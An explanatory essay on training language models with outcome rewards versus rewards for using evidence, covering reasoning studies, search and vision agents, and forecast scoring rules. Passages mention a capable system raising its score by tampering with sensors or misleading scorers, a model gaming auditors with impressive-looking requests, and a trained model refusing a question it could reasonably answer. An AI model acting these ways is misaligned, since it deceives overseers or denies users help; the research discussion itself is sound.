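In an early study, published by Sarbin in 1943, counselors predicted new college students' grades using an interview, a personality inventory, an eight-page personal record and several test scores. An equation that used only an aptitude score and high school grades did about as well as the counselors for women and significantly better for men. Scoring the two methods on how thoroughly they examined each student would have favored the counselors, which is a good reason to judge methods by their results.

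The formulas could also be simple. In 1928, the sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were favorable for each of 3,000 parolees. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl cite Robyn Dawes, among others, for the finding that such formulas can work remarkably well with equal or even randomly scrambled weights.

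Grove and Meehl reject the common objection that statistics describe groups, while a doctor treats one unique person. They imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose between a six-chamber revolver with one live round and another with five live rounds. The prisoner would be foolish to think the odds irrelevant. They grant that it can be hard to say which group's frequency applies to a given person.

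None of this shows that a model may skip the evidence, because the formulas based their predictions on facts about each case. Sarbin's equation needed every student's aptitude score and grades. Another early study, by Wittman, used a 30-item scale to predict how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, and some of the items were psychiatrists' own impressions of the patient. By the percentages that Grove and Meehl give for each outcome, the scale was right for about 81% of patients and the psychiatric staff for about 45%. Predicting the most common outcome, no improvement, for everyone would have been right for 41%. The scale, which combined the facts in a fixed way, was therefore about twice as accurate as a prediction that ignored the patient, while the staff were only slightly more accurate. The literature is a strong argument against rewarding a model for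 *appearing* to deliberate over a case, but it gives little support for ignoring the case.

### What a reward on the total can teach

A theoretical result also supports outcome rewards. Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model that receives a single reward at the end of each attempt needs only moderately more data to learn than one that receives a reward for every step.

Their method starts with recorded attempts, each with a total reward but no rewards for single steps. It fits a model of step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, then passes the estimated step rewards to an ordinary learning algorithm. For any policy (a rule for choosing actions), the error in its estimated value is, with high probability and up to a constant factor, at most

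H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here *H* is the number of steps, *n* is the number of recorded attempts, |R| is the number of candidate reward models and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. *C* measures how well the records cover what the policy does. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the policy takes that action in that state to how often the recorded attempts did.

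The result matters because *C* can be far smaller than the ratio a simpler analysis would use, which compares the frequencies of whole sequences of actions. Suppose there are 20 steps with two choices at each, the records come from random choices, and the state shows only which step it is. A policy that always makes the first choice produces its sequence about a million times as often as the records do. But it makes each choice only twice as often, so *C* is 2.

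The proof shows that totals can't easily hide errors in the step rewards, even though an overestimate at one step can cancel an underestimate at another. If many recorded attempts reach the same state by different routes and leave it by different routes, the errors before and after that state have to cancel in nearly every combination, which is possible only if the errors hardly vary from one route to another.

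The conditions are demanding. The records must cover what the new policy will do, the true reward must be among the candidates, and the total must be the sum of the step rewards. What happens after a state must not depend on how the agent reached it. This last condition helps little with a language model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because its state is the whole text so far and no two routes lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that *C* then becomes essentially as large as the ratio for whole sequences.

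The theorem also assumes records collected in advance. For a model that learns from its own new attempts, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) find in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that outcome rewards are again almost as good as step rewards if good coverage is possible. But they also construct two-step problems for which "no harder" is false. In these problems, the number of attempts needed grows with the square of the number of dimensions in the reward function if the model sees step rewards, but exponentially if it sees only the total.

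An even larger limitation is that the reported total may leave out the value of the process. Suppose the clinic values a correct diagnosis at 1 point and reading the test result at 0.1. If each record gives the full value of the attempt (1.1 for a correct diagnosis after reading the result, 1 for a correct diagnosis without reading it), the method can work out that reading is worth 0.1. But a program that checks only the diagnosis reports 1 in both cases. The method cannot learn from these reports that anyone objected to skipping the test, no matter how many it receives, and a theorem about learning efficiently from the reported total does not change that. If an undesirable process always earns the full outcome reward, successful learning will not remove it.

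Step rewards calculated from outcomes have the same weakness. Jia and colleagues prove that scoring each action by its *advantage* doesn't change which policy is best. An action's advantage is how much better the final outcome is, on average, after that action than after the policy's usual choice. In the clinic, if a model already answers yes whenever it hasn't read the test result, reading it has an advantage of at most zero, and a negative one if the model then follows the test.

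### Whether rewarding answers improves reasoning

Outcome rewards can nevertheless improve reasoning in practice. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, a model without this kind of training, with a version that other researchers had trained on 17,000 mathematics problems using a reward for the final answer alone. Earlier work had found that if each model gets enough attempts at a problem, the untrained one catches up, which suggested that training had only made existing abilities more dependable. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the untrained model's late successes were lucky. They introduced a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of *K* attempts has both a correct answer and sound reasoning. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.)

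On the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the trained model was clearly ahead on this measure for every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its lead was smaller on two easier or older sets of problems. The trained model showed no improvement on a set with many physics questions, which were unlike the training problems.

Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for answers can favor sound reasoning. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Let α be the chance of a correct answer after sound reasoning, β the chance after unsound reasoning, *p* the share of attempts with sound reasoning and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With many attempts per problem, the average score of a sound attempt relative to its group is

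(1 − p) × (α − β) / σ

Training makes sound reasoning more common whenever α, the accuracy of sound reasoning, is larger than β, the accuracy of unsound reasoning. That assumption is plausible in competition mathematics, because a faulty derivation seldom ends in the right number. It fails in the clinic, where always saying yes gives a β of 0.95. If "sound" means following the test, α is 0.90. If it means applying Bayes' rule to the test result, α is also 0.95, and the reward favors neither reading the result nor skipping it.

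Even in mathematics the improvement was incomplete. Wen and colleagues repeated the training themselves and followed problems that the model eventually answered correctly almost every time. After 400 training steps, the median share of those correct answers that also had sound reasoning was only about 70%. The method learns by comparing the rewards of different attempts, so the model could learn little more once nearly all its attempts earned the same reward. The 70% is approximate because the judge makes errors, but a large remainder of faulty reasoning is what one would expect from a reward that provides no further training signal once the answers are right.

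TIPS, a training method developed by Fan and colleagues, provides stronger evidence that rewarding answers can teach a model to check steps. The model receives a worked solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then judges whether the whole solution is correct. Only this last verdict affects the reward. The researchers trained on about 3,200 solutions and tested the models on ProcessBench, which requires finding the first wrong step or recognizing that there is none. One version of Qwen3-4B, a small model, improved from 63.8 to 77.7 out of 100. Another version, built to reason at greater length, improved from 60.3 to 85.2. The first version scored only 61.7 when trained on step labels estimated by repeatedly continuing the solution from each step.

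Training improved the model's step-checking by 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning, but by only 0.7 points when it gave only labels. The average gains for three models were also smaller, at 2.5 to 5.4 points, on the records of agents that searched for information or used tools. Fan and colleagues suggest that an agent often fails because it left out an action or gathered too little evidence, so there may be no visibly wrong step to find. Failing to consult the evidence is one such omission.

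Their theory gives a lower bound, in bits, on how much the written reasoning must reveal about which steps are valid:

information about the steps ≥ uncertainty about the answer before reasoning − uncertainty due to the model's errors − uncertainty that remains once the validity of every step is known

When 95% of patients have a disease, a model that knows only this base rate starts with 0.29 bits of uncertainty about a diagnosis, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. If it always says yes, it is wrong 5% of the time, which makes the second term 0.29 bits too. The two cancel, so the model's reasoning need not contain any information about the evidence. If only half the patients had the disease, the reasoning of a model with the same error rate would have to contain 0.71 bits of that information, minus the last term.

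Fan and colleagues saw Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct develop a shortcut. It quickly got better at judging whole solutions, but its ability to find the wrong step peaked early and then declined. A related model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning improved at both. Whether an outcome reward teaches a model to check the steps therefore depends on how the model already reasons as well as on the task.

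### Sound reasons and wrong answers

Defenders of outcome rewards can also point out that good reasoning does not guarantee a good answer. Huang and colleagues trained small models to make decisions for a user, such as whether to buy an insurance policy, from files that mixed legitimate evidence with material planted to mislead them. They then classified 100 replies from one of these models, which had 8 billion parameters:

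| | Correct decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons grounded in legitimate evidence | 70 | 19 |
| Reasons weakly grounded or ungrounded | 8 | 3 |

A reward for grounded reasons alone would have gone to 89 replies, including 19 that gave the user the wrong decision. A reward for correct decisions would have gone to 78, including 8 with poor support. For a user who has to act on the reply, rewarding a poorly supported correct decision is a less serious mistake than rewarding a wrong one.

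"Grounded" is a weak standard, though. In the researchers' example of a wrong decision with grounded reasons, the model had to judge whether the evidence supported a claim of outside influence on a policy decision. It cited a genuine statement that the decision had rested only on authorized evidence, then concluded that the claim was supported, when the full file refuted it. The citation was accurate but the inference was bad, and a better judge of reasoning would have marked it down. In the clinic, a purer example, the Bayesian model reasons correctly about every patient and still gives 50 wrong answers because the test is imperfect. An outcome reward penalizes it for those 50 although it could not have done better with the same information.

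A scoring scale can give some credit for reasons without rewarding a wrong answer more than a right one. In Huang and colleagues' training, a correct decision earned 1 point if its reasons were fully grounded and 0.5 if they were ungrounded. Wrong decisions earned between −1 and −0.5, depending on their reasons. On this scale, always saying yes in the clinic without looking at the test would earn 425 points, and following the test would earn 850. If the judge accepted "the result was negative, but most such patients have the disease" as a grounded reason, the Bayesian would earn 925, and so would a model that had settled on "yes" in advance and then recited the result.

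## The case for rewarding the use of evidence

Developers can reward a model for correct diagnoses only if someone can find out which patients had the disease. Where nobody can, developers could still reward the model for reading the test result and reasoning from it. Many who favor such rewards would use them even where the correct diagnosis is known, because rewarding the answer alone also rewards lucky guesses.

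### Tasks without a measurable outcome

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), written for the research organization Ought, makes the general argument. Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that people already trust many things without having seen similar things succeed. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Long-range forecasts and government policy are in the same position, since outcome data for them is "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather. Measuring whether people keep watching a video is much easier. Developers who can train only on measured outcomes will therefore get systems that are better at holding attention than at predicting what a vaccine will do over thirty years.

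Stuhlmüller and Byun also worry that a capable system will raise its score in ways nobody wanted. A score usually records whether things seem good, and a system could improve it by tampering with sensors or misleading the people scoring it. They would instead split a long task into short steps that people understand, and train each step on human examples and feedback. For example, to find out whether iron supplements are worth taking, a model would search for studies, check who took part and whether the trial was randomized, discard the weak ones and summarize the rest. It would get credit for checking the trials even if the final advice was wrong.

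They concede that training a whole system on its final score nearly always improves that score, and that computer vision and language processing both abandoned structured systems for this reason. They hope that one part of a process-based system could review every proposed change and reject those that would make each part's purpose less clear. An early critic saw no reason why the people running such a system would keep that rule when dropping it would improve their results. In the clinic, dropping the test gains 50 correct answers per 1,000, which shows how strong the temptation can be. Another objection is that thousands of understandable steps may be harder to predict as a whole than a system trained for one known outcome. If so, people's effort is better spent on specifying the outcome well.

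*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (Byrnes, 2023) analyzes a related proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk. The model thinks in isolation and proposes a step, and auditors sometimes rate the proposal before anyone carries it out. The rating is used to update only the thinking that led to that step, so training can't reinforce a harmful action just because it worked. Byrnes agrees that this removes one danger, but expects it to make advanced models much less capable, perhaps unable to do anything significant.

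One problem is that auditors see only the step a model proposes, not the thinking behind it. This matters especially when the step is to gather information. Byrnes imagines a model that is designing a laser sensor for cars and proposes to buy an official safety standard for $225. Its stated reason is that it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. That may be true, or the model may already be able to calculate the limit and have learned that such requests score well. Auditors can reward only the information-gathering that looks useful to them. In the clinic, they might end up training a model to order tests that impress doctors, whether or not the results could change its diagnosis.

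### Early results from mathematics

The first large experiments compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers in mathematics. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues used grade-school problems. Feedback on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as feedback on steps, with less labeling. But sound reasoning required feedback on the steps or a learned reward model that approximated that feedback. Uesato and colleagues reduced wrong final answers from 16.8% in the best earlier results to 12.7%, and reasoning errors among correct answers from 14.0% to 3.4%.

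Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder competition problems and collected about 800,000 human labels for individual solution steps. They trained one model to rate solutions step by step and another to rate them from final answers alone, then had each pick the best of up to 1,860 attempts at a problem. The step-by-step model's picks were correct on 78.2% of problems, and the other model's on 72.4%.

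These results made process rewards credible, but they have little bearing on consulting evidence. A mathematics problem states everything needed to solve it, so no step requires gathering more information, and a solver who skips a step is not relying on a base rate. The methods below are for models that must fetch information or inspect an image. They also calculate the reward instead of asking a person whether a step looks sensible, which avoids part of Byrnes's objection.

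### Scoring a guess by the evidence behind it

Sin and colleagues, whose four-cup example appeared earlier, train models on simulated puzzles using a method called Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs (RLVB). The simulator is programmed with how every possible observation relates to the hidden answer, so it can calculate the exact posterior probability of each answer after every step. A reference player, the "teacher," uses these probabilities to choose between answering and looking further. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would have taken the same action.

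The cups show how this works, with the red cylinder equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4.

1. The teacher values an answer at the natural logarithm of its chance of being right. Here that is log(0.5), or −0.69.
2. Lifting another cup settles the question but uses up a step, which costs 2% of the final reward. Its value is log(0.98), or −0.02.
3. The teacher turns this gap into probabilities so steeply that it would answer now only about once in 840 times. When it did, it would pick either cup with equal probability.
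4. Naming cup 4 therefore has a probability of about 0.0006, and the logarithm of that is −7.42. Lifting either remaining cup earns almost exactly 0.

An agent that names cup 4 gets −7.42 whether or not the cylinder is there. Some process rewards would reward the lucky guess, just as an outcome reward would. One method in the comparison used a language-model judge with access to the object's location. When "cup 4" happens to be true, such a judge scores that belief higher than "cup 2 or cup 4," the only belief the evidence supports.

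Sin and colleagues trained three small vision-language models and tested each on three benchmarks, for nine settings in all. HiddenGames contains new versions of the training puzzles. The other two benchmarks use tasks that were not part of the training. In Pro-Worlds, the model sees a large picture only through a small movable window, and in RoboQuest it searches and inspects things in simulated kitchens. Accuracy rose in all nine settings, from an average of 25.6% to 42.7%, a gain of 17.1 percentage points. The method with the judge gained 7.9 points on average. Two standard methods that rewarded only the outcome lowered accuracy by 1.0 and 5.1 points.

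Some of RLVB's advantage over outcome rewards may come from giving feedback on every turn rather than from refusing to reward lucky answers. Under one of the outcome-only methods, between 19% and 53% of the groups of attempts gave no signal because every attempt in the group got the same reward. Before each action, the RLVB models also listed the answers they still considered possible, which by itself added 3.8 points without any training.

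To find out where the gain came from, the researchers counted evidence as "sufficient" once the most probable answer had a posterior probability of at least 95%. In RoboQuest, which has no exact posterior, they checked whether the model had observed everything the task required. The table combines the three models and leaves out a few tasks that these measures don't fit.

| | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
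|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes answered with sufficient evidence, before training | 8% | 0.4% | 36% |
| Episodes answered with sufficient evidence, after training | 51% | 12% | 74% |
| Change in accuracy from having more evidence (points) | +26.7 | +15.8 | +31.8 |
| Change in accuracy at equal evidence (points) | −8.5 | −2.8 | +0.3 |

The whole gain from RLVB came from answering later, which helps a great deal when answering too early was the main problem. At the same level of evidence, the trained models were no more accurate than the untrained ones, and on HiddenGames they were less accurate. Wrong answers given despite sufficient evidence rose from 2–4% of episodes to 10–15%, mostly because the models now reached the decisive observation and misread it. They also did not learn to choose more informative steps.

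The problem here seems to have been that the models didn't act on what they had written. When the evidence was insufficient and the untrained models had just written that several answers were possible, they still answered 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the setting. After training, they did so 0.1% to 2.2% of the time. Rewarding the written statement didn't have this effect, and the models needed a reward for acting on it. In a test with one of the models, rewarding only the accuracy of the statement left accuracy on HiddenGames at 24.6%, against 24.5% without training, and lowered it on the other two benchmarks.

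Patience is also a disadvantage when further investigation reveals little. In the MineSweeper puzzles, the models seldom learned much from a step and often continued until they ran out of turns. About 19% of HiddenGames episodes ended without an answer after training, compared with 7% before, and nearly all of these were MineSweeper episodes.

### The same rule with a 95% prior

The model has very little information at the start of a typical HiddenGames puzzle. Among the 500 test games that end in a named answer, the best first-turn guess is right only 18% of the time, so a penalty for guessing early is easy to defend. The clinic starts from a 95% prior, and RLVB's rule gives a different result there.

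Answering "yes" without reading the test has a value of log(0.95), or −0.051. If the model reads the test, it will be 99.4% sure with probability 0.86 and 68% sure with probability 0.14. The average of the two logarithms is −0.059, and the penalty for the extra step lowers it to −0.080. The teacher therefore gives a probability of 57% to answering without looking and 43% to reading the test first. A model that answers "yes" without reading the test would score −0.56, and one that reads it first would score −0.84. If half the patients had the disease, the same calculation would give a "yes" without reading about −6.4. The teacher starts to favor reading the test when prevalence falls below roughly 86%.

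The test has a lower value than not looking, even before the step itself is counted against it. This may seem odd given Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers expected utility, but the teacher maximizes the average *logarithm* of its chance of being right. "Yes" is right for 95% of patients either way, yet splitting them into groups with 99.4% and 68% lowers the average logarithm. Sin and colleagues acknowledge that this criterion makes the teacher averse to risk. The threshold for sufficient evidence has a similar quirk, since a "yes" given without reading the test result just meets the 95% standard, while a "yes" given after a negative result falls well short of it.

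RLVB therefore penalizes answers that are poorly supported, and it counts a known base rate as support. It is the wrong rule for developers who want a model to examine every patient. It also doesn't account for how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a wrong "yes" does five times the harm of a wrong "no," reading the tests prevents harm equivalent to 130 wrong "no" answers per 1,000 patients, but the teacher would still favor skipping them.

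The method also has a more basic limit, because it works only if somebody knows the rules. A simulator can calculate a posterior for cups, but nobody can calculate one for an open-ended web search, where the possible answers and the reliability of each page are unknown.

### Comparing the next step with and without the evidence

*Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is concerned with agents that form an answer from memory and then search only to confirm it. Its method, CIPO, is for models that answer questions by searching a collection of documents over several turns. CIPO measures how much the evidence affects what the model does next, so it doesn't need a posterior.

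After a search returns some text, the model writes its next step, which consists of some reasoning and usually another search query. CIPO then calculates how probable that same step was under two conditions. In one, the model can use the retrieved text as normal. In the other, the text stays in place but a mask prevents the model from drawing on it while the step is scored. The evidence score for a step of *m* tokens is

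score = (1/*m*) × [log P(step, text visible) − log P(step, text masked)]

If each token is on average twice as probable with the text visible, the score is log(2), or 0.69. A score near zero means the model would probably have written the same thing without the text. The calculation takes one extra scoring pass and needs no human labels, and it lengthened each training step by 5% to 9%. CIPO scales the evidence scores and the final-answer reward separately so that neither dominates. It then adds them up so that each turn gets credit for itself and for what follows.

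The researchers tested CIPO with Qwen2.5-7B, an older open model, on seven question sets. They measured F1, which scores an answer's word overlap with the reference answer from 0 to 1. CIPO averaged 0.504. The best rival, IGPO, which rewards each turn for making the correct answer more probable, averaged 0.457, and a standard outcome reward averaged 0.429. Three of the seven sets were not used in training. On two of these, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, CIPO scored 0.322 and 0.552, while the best rivals scored 0.302 and 0.501. On the third, PopQA, CIPO scored 0.482, slightly behind IGPO at 0.488. The advantage mostly carried over to new questions, though all seven sets ask for short factual answers.

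A separate check supports the claim that CIPO changed how models reach their answers. GPT-5.5 judged whether each attempt was driven mainly by the retrieved text or by the model's own knowledge. Among correct answers, 70.2% were driven mainly by the retrieved text under CIPO and 59.4% under IGPO. Among all answers, the figures were 41.9% and 29.9%. GPT-5.5 had to infer the source of each answer from the written reasoning, which may not show what produced it. Its instructions also classed attempts in which a search only confirmed an existing guess as driven by the model's own knowledge, which is debatable if a different search result would have changed the answer.

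The most useful result for deciding what to reward comes from training with each part alone:

| Reward used in training | Relied on text that supports the answer | Relied on irrelevant text | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 21.9% | 11.3% | 0.372 |
| Evidence score only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 0.430 |
| Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 0.504 |

The evidence score alone made models rely more on whatever they had retrieved, and reliance on irrelevant text rose to 28.9%. Adding the reward for the final answer cut that reliance to 9.1%. The table somewhat overstates the benefit of the evidence score because its baseline of 0.372 comes from an existing search agent, while the standard outcome reward reached 0.429 in the comparison above. Against that stronger baseline, the evidence score alone did not improve accuracy, but the two rewards together improved it by about 0.075.

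The evidence score is not enough on its own, because a misleading page can shift the model's behavior as much as a good one. Guo and colleagues show that, before averaging over tokens, the score's expected value is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the retrieved text shifts that behavior. In another experiment, with a smaller model, they masked only the unhelpful passages when calculating the score, which in effect rewarded the model for being influenced by them. Its reliance on irrelevant text rose to 45.3%, and its F1 was 0.345, compared with 0.456 for normal CIPO.

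A similar score could mislead in the clinic. Suppose a model gives each answer as often as the probability it assigns to that answer. It answers "no" 5% of the time without the test and 32% of the time after a negative result. Applied directly to the diagnosis, the formula would give +1.86 to a "no" after a negative result and −0.34 to a "yes," although "yes" is correct for 95 of the 140 patients with negative results. CIPO also scores written reasoning, so a model could earn credit for "yes" by first writing that the result was negative but most such patients are sick, a sentence that is much more probable when the result is visible. This would be good reasoning if the model based its answer on it, but the score cannot show whether it did.

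### Hiding part of an image, or a tool's reply

*Evidence-RL* and *CARE-3D* also hide the evidence and compare probabilities, but they differ in what they hide and whose answer they score.

*Evidence-RL* (2026) trains models that answer questions about images. The method blanks out the region containing the relevant object, because hiding the whole image would show only that the model uses the picture somehow. It replaces the region's features with an average of the surroundings and measures how much this lowers the probability of the model's own answer, then does the same for other regions of similar size. The answer gets a high evidence margin if the relevant region matters more than the others. As a check, the researchers used a random object elsewhere in the image in place of the relevant region, and the average margin fell from 0.268 to 0.015.

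The reward is roughly the score for correctness multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that increases with this margin. In one example, two attempts both give four as the number of wheels on a car in a picture. The first relies on the general fact that sedans have two wheels in front and two behind, and it receives 0.11. The second relies on the picture, which shows one wheel in front, two behind and a spare, and it receives 0.78.

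Qwen3.5-9B averaged 73.8% on nine benchmarks when trained with this reward, compared with 61.2% when the same training rewarded only correctness. The untrained model averaged 62.5%, and the correctness-only version fell from 66% to 36% on one benchmark, so an unusually poor comparison run may account for some of the gap. Three other models trained with this reward improved less over their untrained versions, by 1.3 to 5.9 points.

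Some of the science test questions in *Evidence-RL* come with a blank image. The most telling example asks for the mass of a cement truck and offers 20 tons, 20 pounds and 20 ounces. The untrained model picks 20 tons and is marked correct, while the trained model replies that it cannot determine this from the image and is marked wrong. The researchers regard the refusal as the behavior they were aiming for. A user who wanted to know what a cement truck weighs would disagree, and I think most people would side with the user.

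 Where the picture is blank, looking harder is no help, and general knowledge is all anyone has.

In *CARE-3D*, Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) study agents that answer questions about three-dimensional scenes by calling tools, for example to find an object's position or get a close-up of it. Their first example is an agent that says a pillow is on the bed whether it receives the close-up or a meaningless placeholder. The agent is right in one scene and wrong in another, where the pillow is on a sofa. Their method replaces the tool's reply with the placeholder, measures how much less probable the *true* answer becomes, and uses that drop as a bonus on top of the reward for the agent's own answer.

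The bonus is tied to the true answer, so a misleading reply lowers it, whereas CIPO's evidence score can rise when a model is misled. But Hu and colleagues calculate the bonus before the agent reasons about the reply, so it rewards fetching good evidence rather than using it. An agent that fetches a helpful close-up and then ignores it gets the same bonus as one that uses it, and only the reward for the answer distinguishes them.

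By this measure, the clinic's test is worth reading because its result raises the log-probability of the true answer by about 0.08 on average over the 1,000 patients. RLVB's teacher gave the test a negative value because its score is based only on the most probable answer. The bonus also includes the gain for the 45 healthy patients whose negative result raises the probability of "no" from 5% to 32%, even though "yes" remains the better guess.

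### Bonuses, withheld rewards and penalties

"Rewarding the use of evidence" can mean giving extra points for evidence-driven answers, giving no points for prior-driven ones, or deducting points for prior-driven answers even when they are correct. Suppose a correct answer is normally worth 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" is worth 0. The last column shows the average reward for saying "yes" to a patient whose test result the laboratory has lost.

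| Policy | Always yes, 1,000 patients | Follow the test, 1,000 patients | "Yes" when the result is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 950 | 900 | 0.95 |
| Bonus of 0.1 for each evidence-driven answer | 950 | 1,000 | 0.95 |
| No reward for prior-driven answers | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Minus 1 for each correct prior-driven answer | −950 | 900 | −0.95 |

All three alternatives reward following the test more than always saying "yes," even though following the test produces 50 fewer correct answers. They differ when the test result is missing. With the bonus, the model still does best to say "yes," which is right 19 times out of 20. If prior-driven answers earn nothing, it has no reason to prefer "yes" to "I don't know." Under the penalty, it learns to decline to answer, so the doctor loses a good guess when nothing better is available.

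CIPO and CARE-3D add a bonus, while Evidence-RL withholds most of the reward. RLVB goes furthest by penalizing a correct guess as heavily as a wrong one, but only when the posterior leaves the answer open and another look would help. None of the four deducts points from a correct answer for relying on a strong, well-measured base rate.

In practice, withholding a reward differs little from penalizing, because training that compares attempts discourages the below-average ones. If the two attempts at counting the car's wheels were the only ones in their group, the average reward would be 0.445, and training would discourage the attempt that earned 0.11 even though its answer was correct and its reward positive. A bonus for one attempt also counts against the others, because it raises the group's average. Whether a model still makes good guesses when it has no evidence therefore depends heavily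 on whether its training includes such cases and rewards a sensible guess more than a refusal in them.

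## The case for changing the score and the mix of cases

Developers who would rather not judge how a model reached its answer can instead change how they score answers. If saying yes to every patient in the clinic scores no better than tossing a coin, they don't need to check whether the model read the test results. Weather forecasters were already arguing in 1884 about how to score predictions of rare events. Developers can also change the mix of cases so that no single answer is right most of the time.

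### Finley's tornadoes

From March to May 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts favored tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the combined results:

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

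Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. G. K. Gilbert replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time, without any study of the weather. Gilbert thought Finley was wrong to treat forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult, because tornadoes are so rare.

One remedy is to measure accuracy against the base rate, using what forecasters call a *skill score*:

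skill = (accuracy − accuracy of the most common answer) / (1 − accuracy of the most common answer)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and predicting "no tornado" every time scores 0. Finley made 44 more mistakes than that rule, which made 51, so Finley's skill is −44/51, or −0.86. In the clinic, always saying yes scores 0 and following the test scores −1. A negative score means that a forecaster does worse than always giving the most common answer, but the score is accuracy on a different scale, so it ranks models the same way accuracy does. It also doesn't reflect Finley's ability to identify when tornadoes were more likely. A tornado followed 28% of the tornado forecasts and less than 1% of the others.

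Gilbert's own score gives no credit for the easy successes, the correct forecasts of no tornado. It counts correct tornado forecasts and subtracts the number expected by chance. For 100 tornado forecasts issued at random, that number is about 1.8.

Gilbert's score = (hits − chance hits) / (hits + false alarms + misses − chance hits)

Under this score, Finley gets 26.2/121.2, or 0.216, and always forecasting "no tornado" gets 0. In the clinic, where being healthy is the rare event, following the test gets 0.275 and always saying yes gets 0.

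Later that year, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed another score, equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. He imagined a forecaster who sometimes consults an infallible source and otherwise guesses at random, and asked how often that forecaster would have to consult the source to match the real results. The answer is 52.3% of the time for Finley, 80% for the clinic's test, and zero for always saying yes.

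The mathematician M. H. Doolittle corrected Finley's overall accuracy for chance and got 0.355, but thought the result had no scientific value. Doolittle thought the real error was averaging tornado forecasts with "no tornado" forecasts, and that subtracting chance from the average "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent." That seems too harsh, but the choice of score matters a great deal. In *Verification of Tornado Predictions*, Hazen counted 8 successes, 32 false alarms and 13 misses for June 1885, which is 15% by a simpler ratio that Gilbert had also proposed. Hazen preferred to give weight to how far a tornado was from the center of the district, which raised the same month's score to 49%.

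Each score also encourages a particular kind of forecast. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research center, notes that Peirce's score is close to the detection rate when the event is rare. Finley's 72 false alarms lowered it by only 0.026. A forecaster trying to maximize it would forecast a tornado whenever the probability exceeded the 1.8% base rate, and most people would soon ignore the warnings.

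### What balanced accuracy rewards

Machine-learning researchers often use *balanced accuracy*, the average of accuracy on positive cases and accuracy on negative cases. It ranks models in the same order as Peirce's score. Always saying yes in the clinic gets 100% of the sick patients right and none of the healthy ones, for an average of 50%. Following the test gets 90% of each group right.

A developer could turn this into a training reward by giving about 0.53 points for each correct answer about a sick patient and 10 points for each correct answer about a healthy one. Always saying yes would earn 500 points per 1,000 patients, and following the test would earn 900. This would create a strong incentive to read the test, even though the reward depends only on answers.

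But rewarding balanced accuracy also penalizes a wrong yes 19 times as heavily as a wrong no, simply because sick patients are 19 times as common as healthy ones. If prevalence fell to 80%, the ratio would fall to 4, although a needless operation would do as much harm as before. A model trained this way should say "no" to every patient with a negative result, even though 68% of them have the disease. A doctor who wants to know which answer is more likely would therefore get the wrong one for these patients.

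It also doesn't remove every shortcut. In Bi and colleagues' accident investigations, described earlier, one rule closed cases from certain safety boards and left the others open. Their counts imply a balanced accuracy of about 83% for this rule and about 79% for Gemini, which read the files. The rule falls to 50% only when balanced accuracy is calculated separately within each source. A developer therefore has to know which cues a model could exploit before choosing what to balance.

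### Scoring probabilities

Another approach is to ask for a probability instead of a yes or no. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. If a model believes the answer is yes with probability *q* but states *p*, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The last term is zero only when the model states what it believes, so exaggerating and hedging both make the expected score worse. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

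A model that gives a probability of 95% for every patient in the clinic has an average Brier score of 0.0475. A model that applies Bayes' rule to the test result gives 99.4% or 68%, depending on the result, and averages about 0.0355. The table compares the three scores. Its Brier score for the model that follows the test assumes that the model assigns the test result a probability of 100%.

| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) |
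|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes, stating 95% | 95% | 50% | 0.0475 |
| Follow the test, stating 100% or 0% | 90% | 90% | 0.1000 |
| Read the test and apply Bayes' rule, stating 99.4% or 68% | 95% | 50% | 0.0355 |

Balanced accuracy gives the same score to the model that reasons correctly and the model that ignores the test, because both answer yes for everyone. The Brier score ranks the model that reasons correctly first. It ranks the model that trusts the test completely below the one that ignores it, which is reasonable because the former tells 95 sick patients that they are certainly healthy.

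Reading the test improves the expected score by the average squared change in the model's probability. Any evidence that changes the probability therefore helps, even if it never changes the yes-or-no answer, as in Ramsey's argument about a continuous range of acts.

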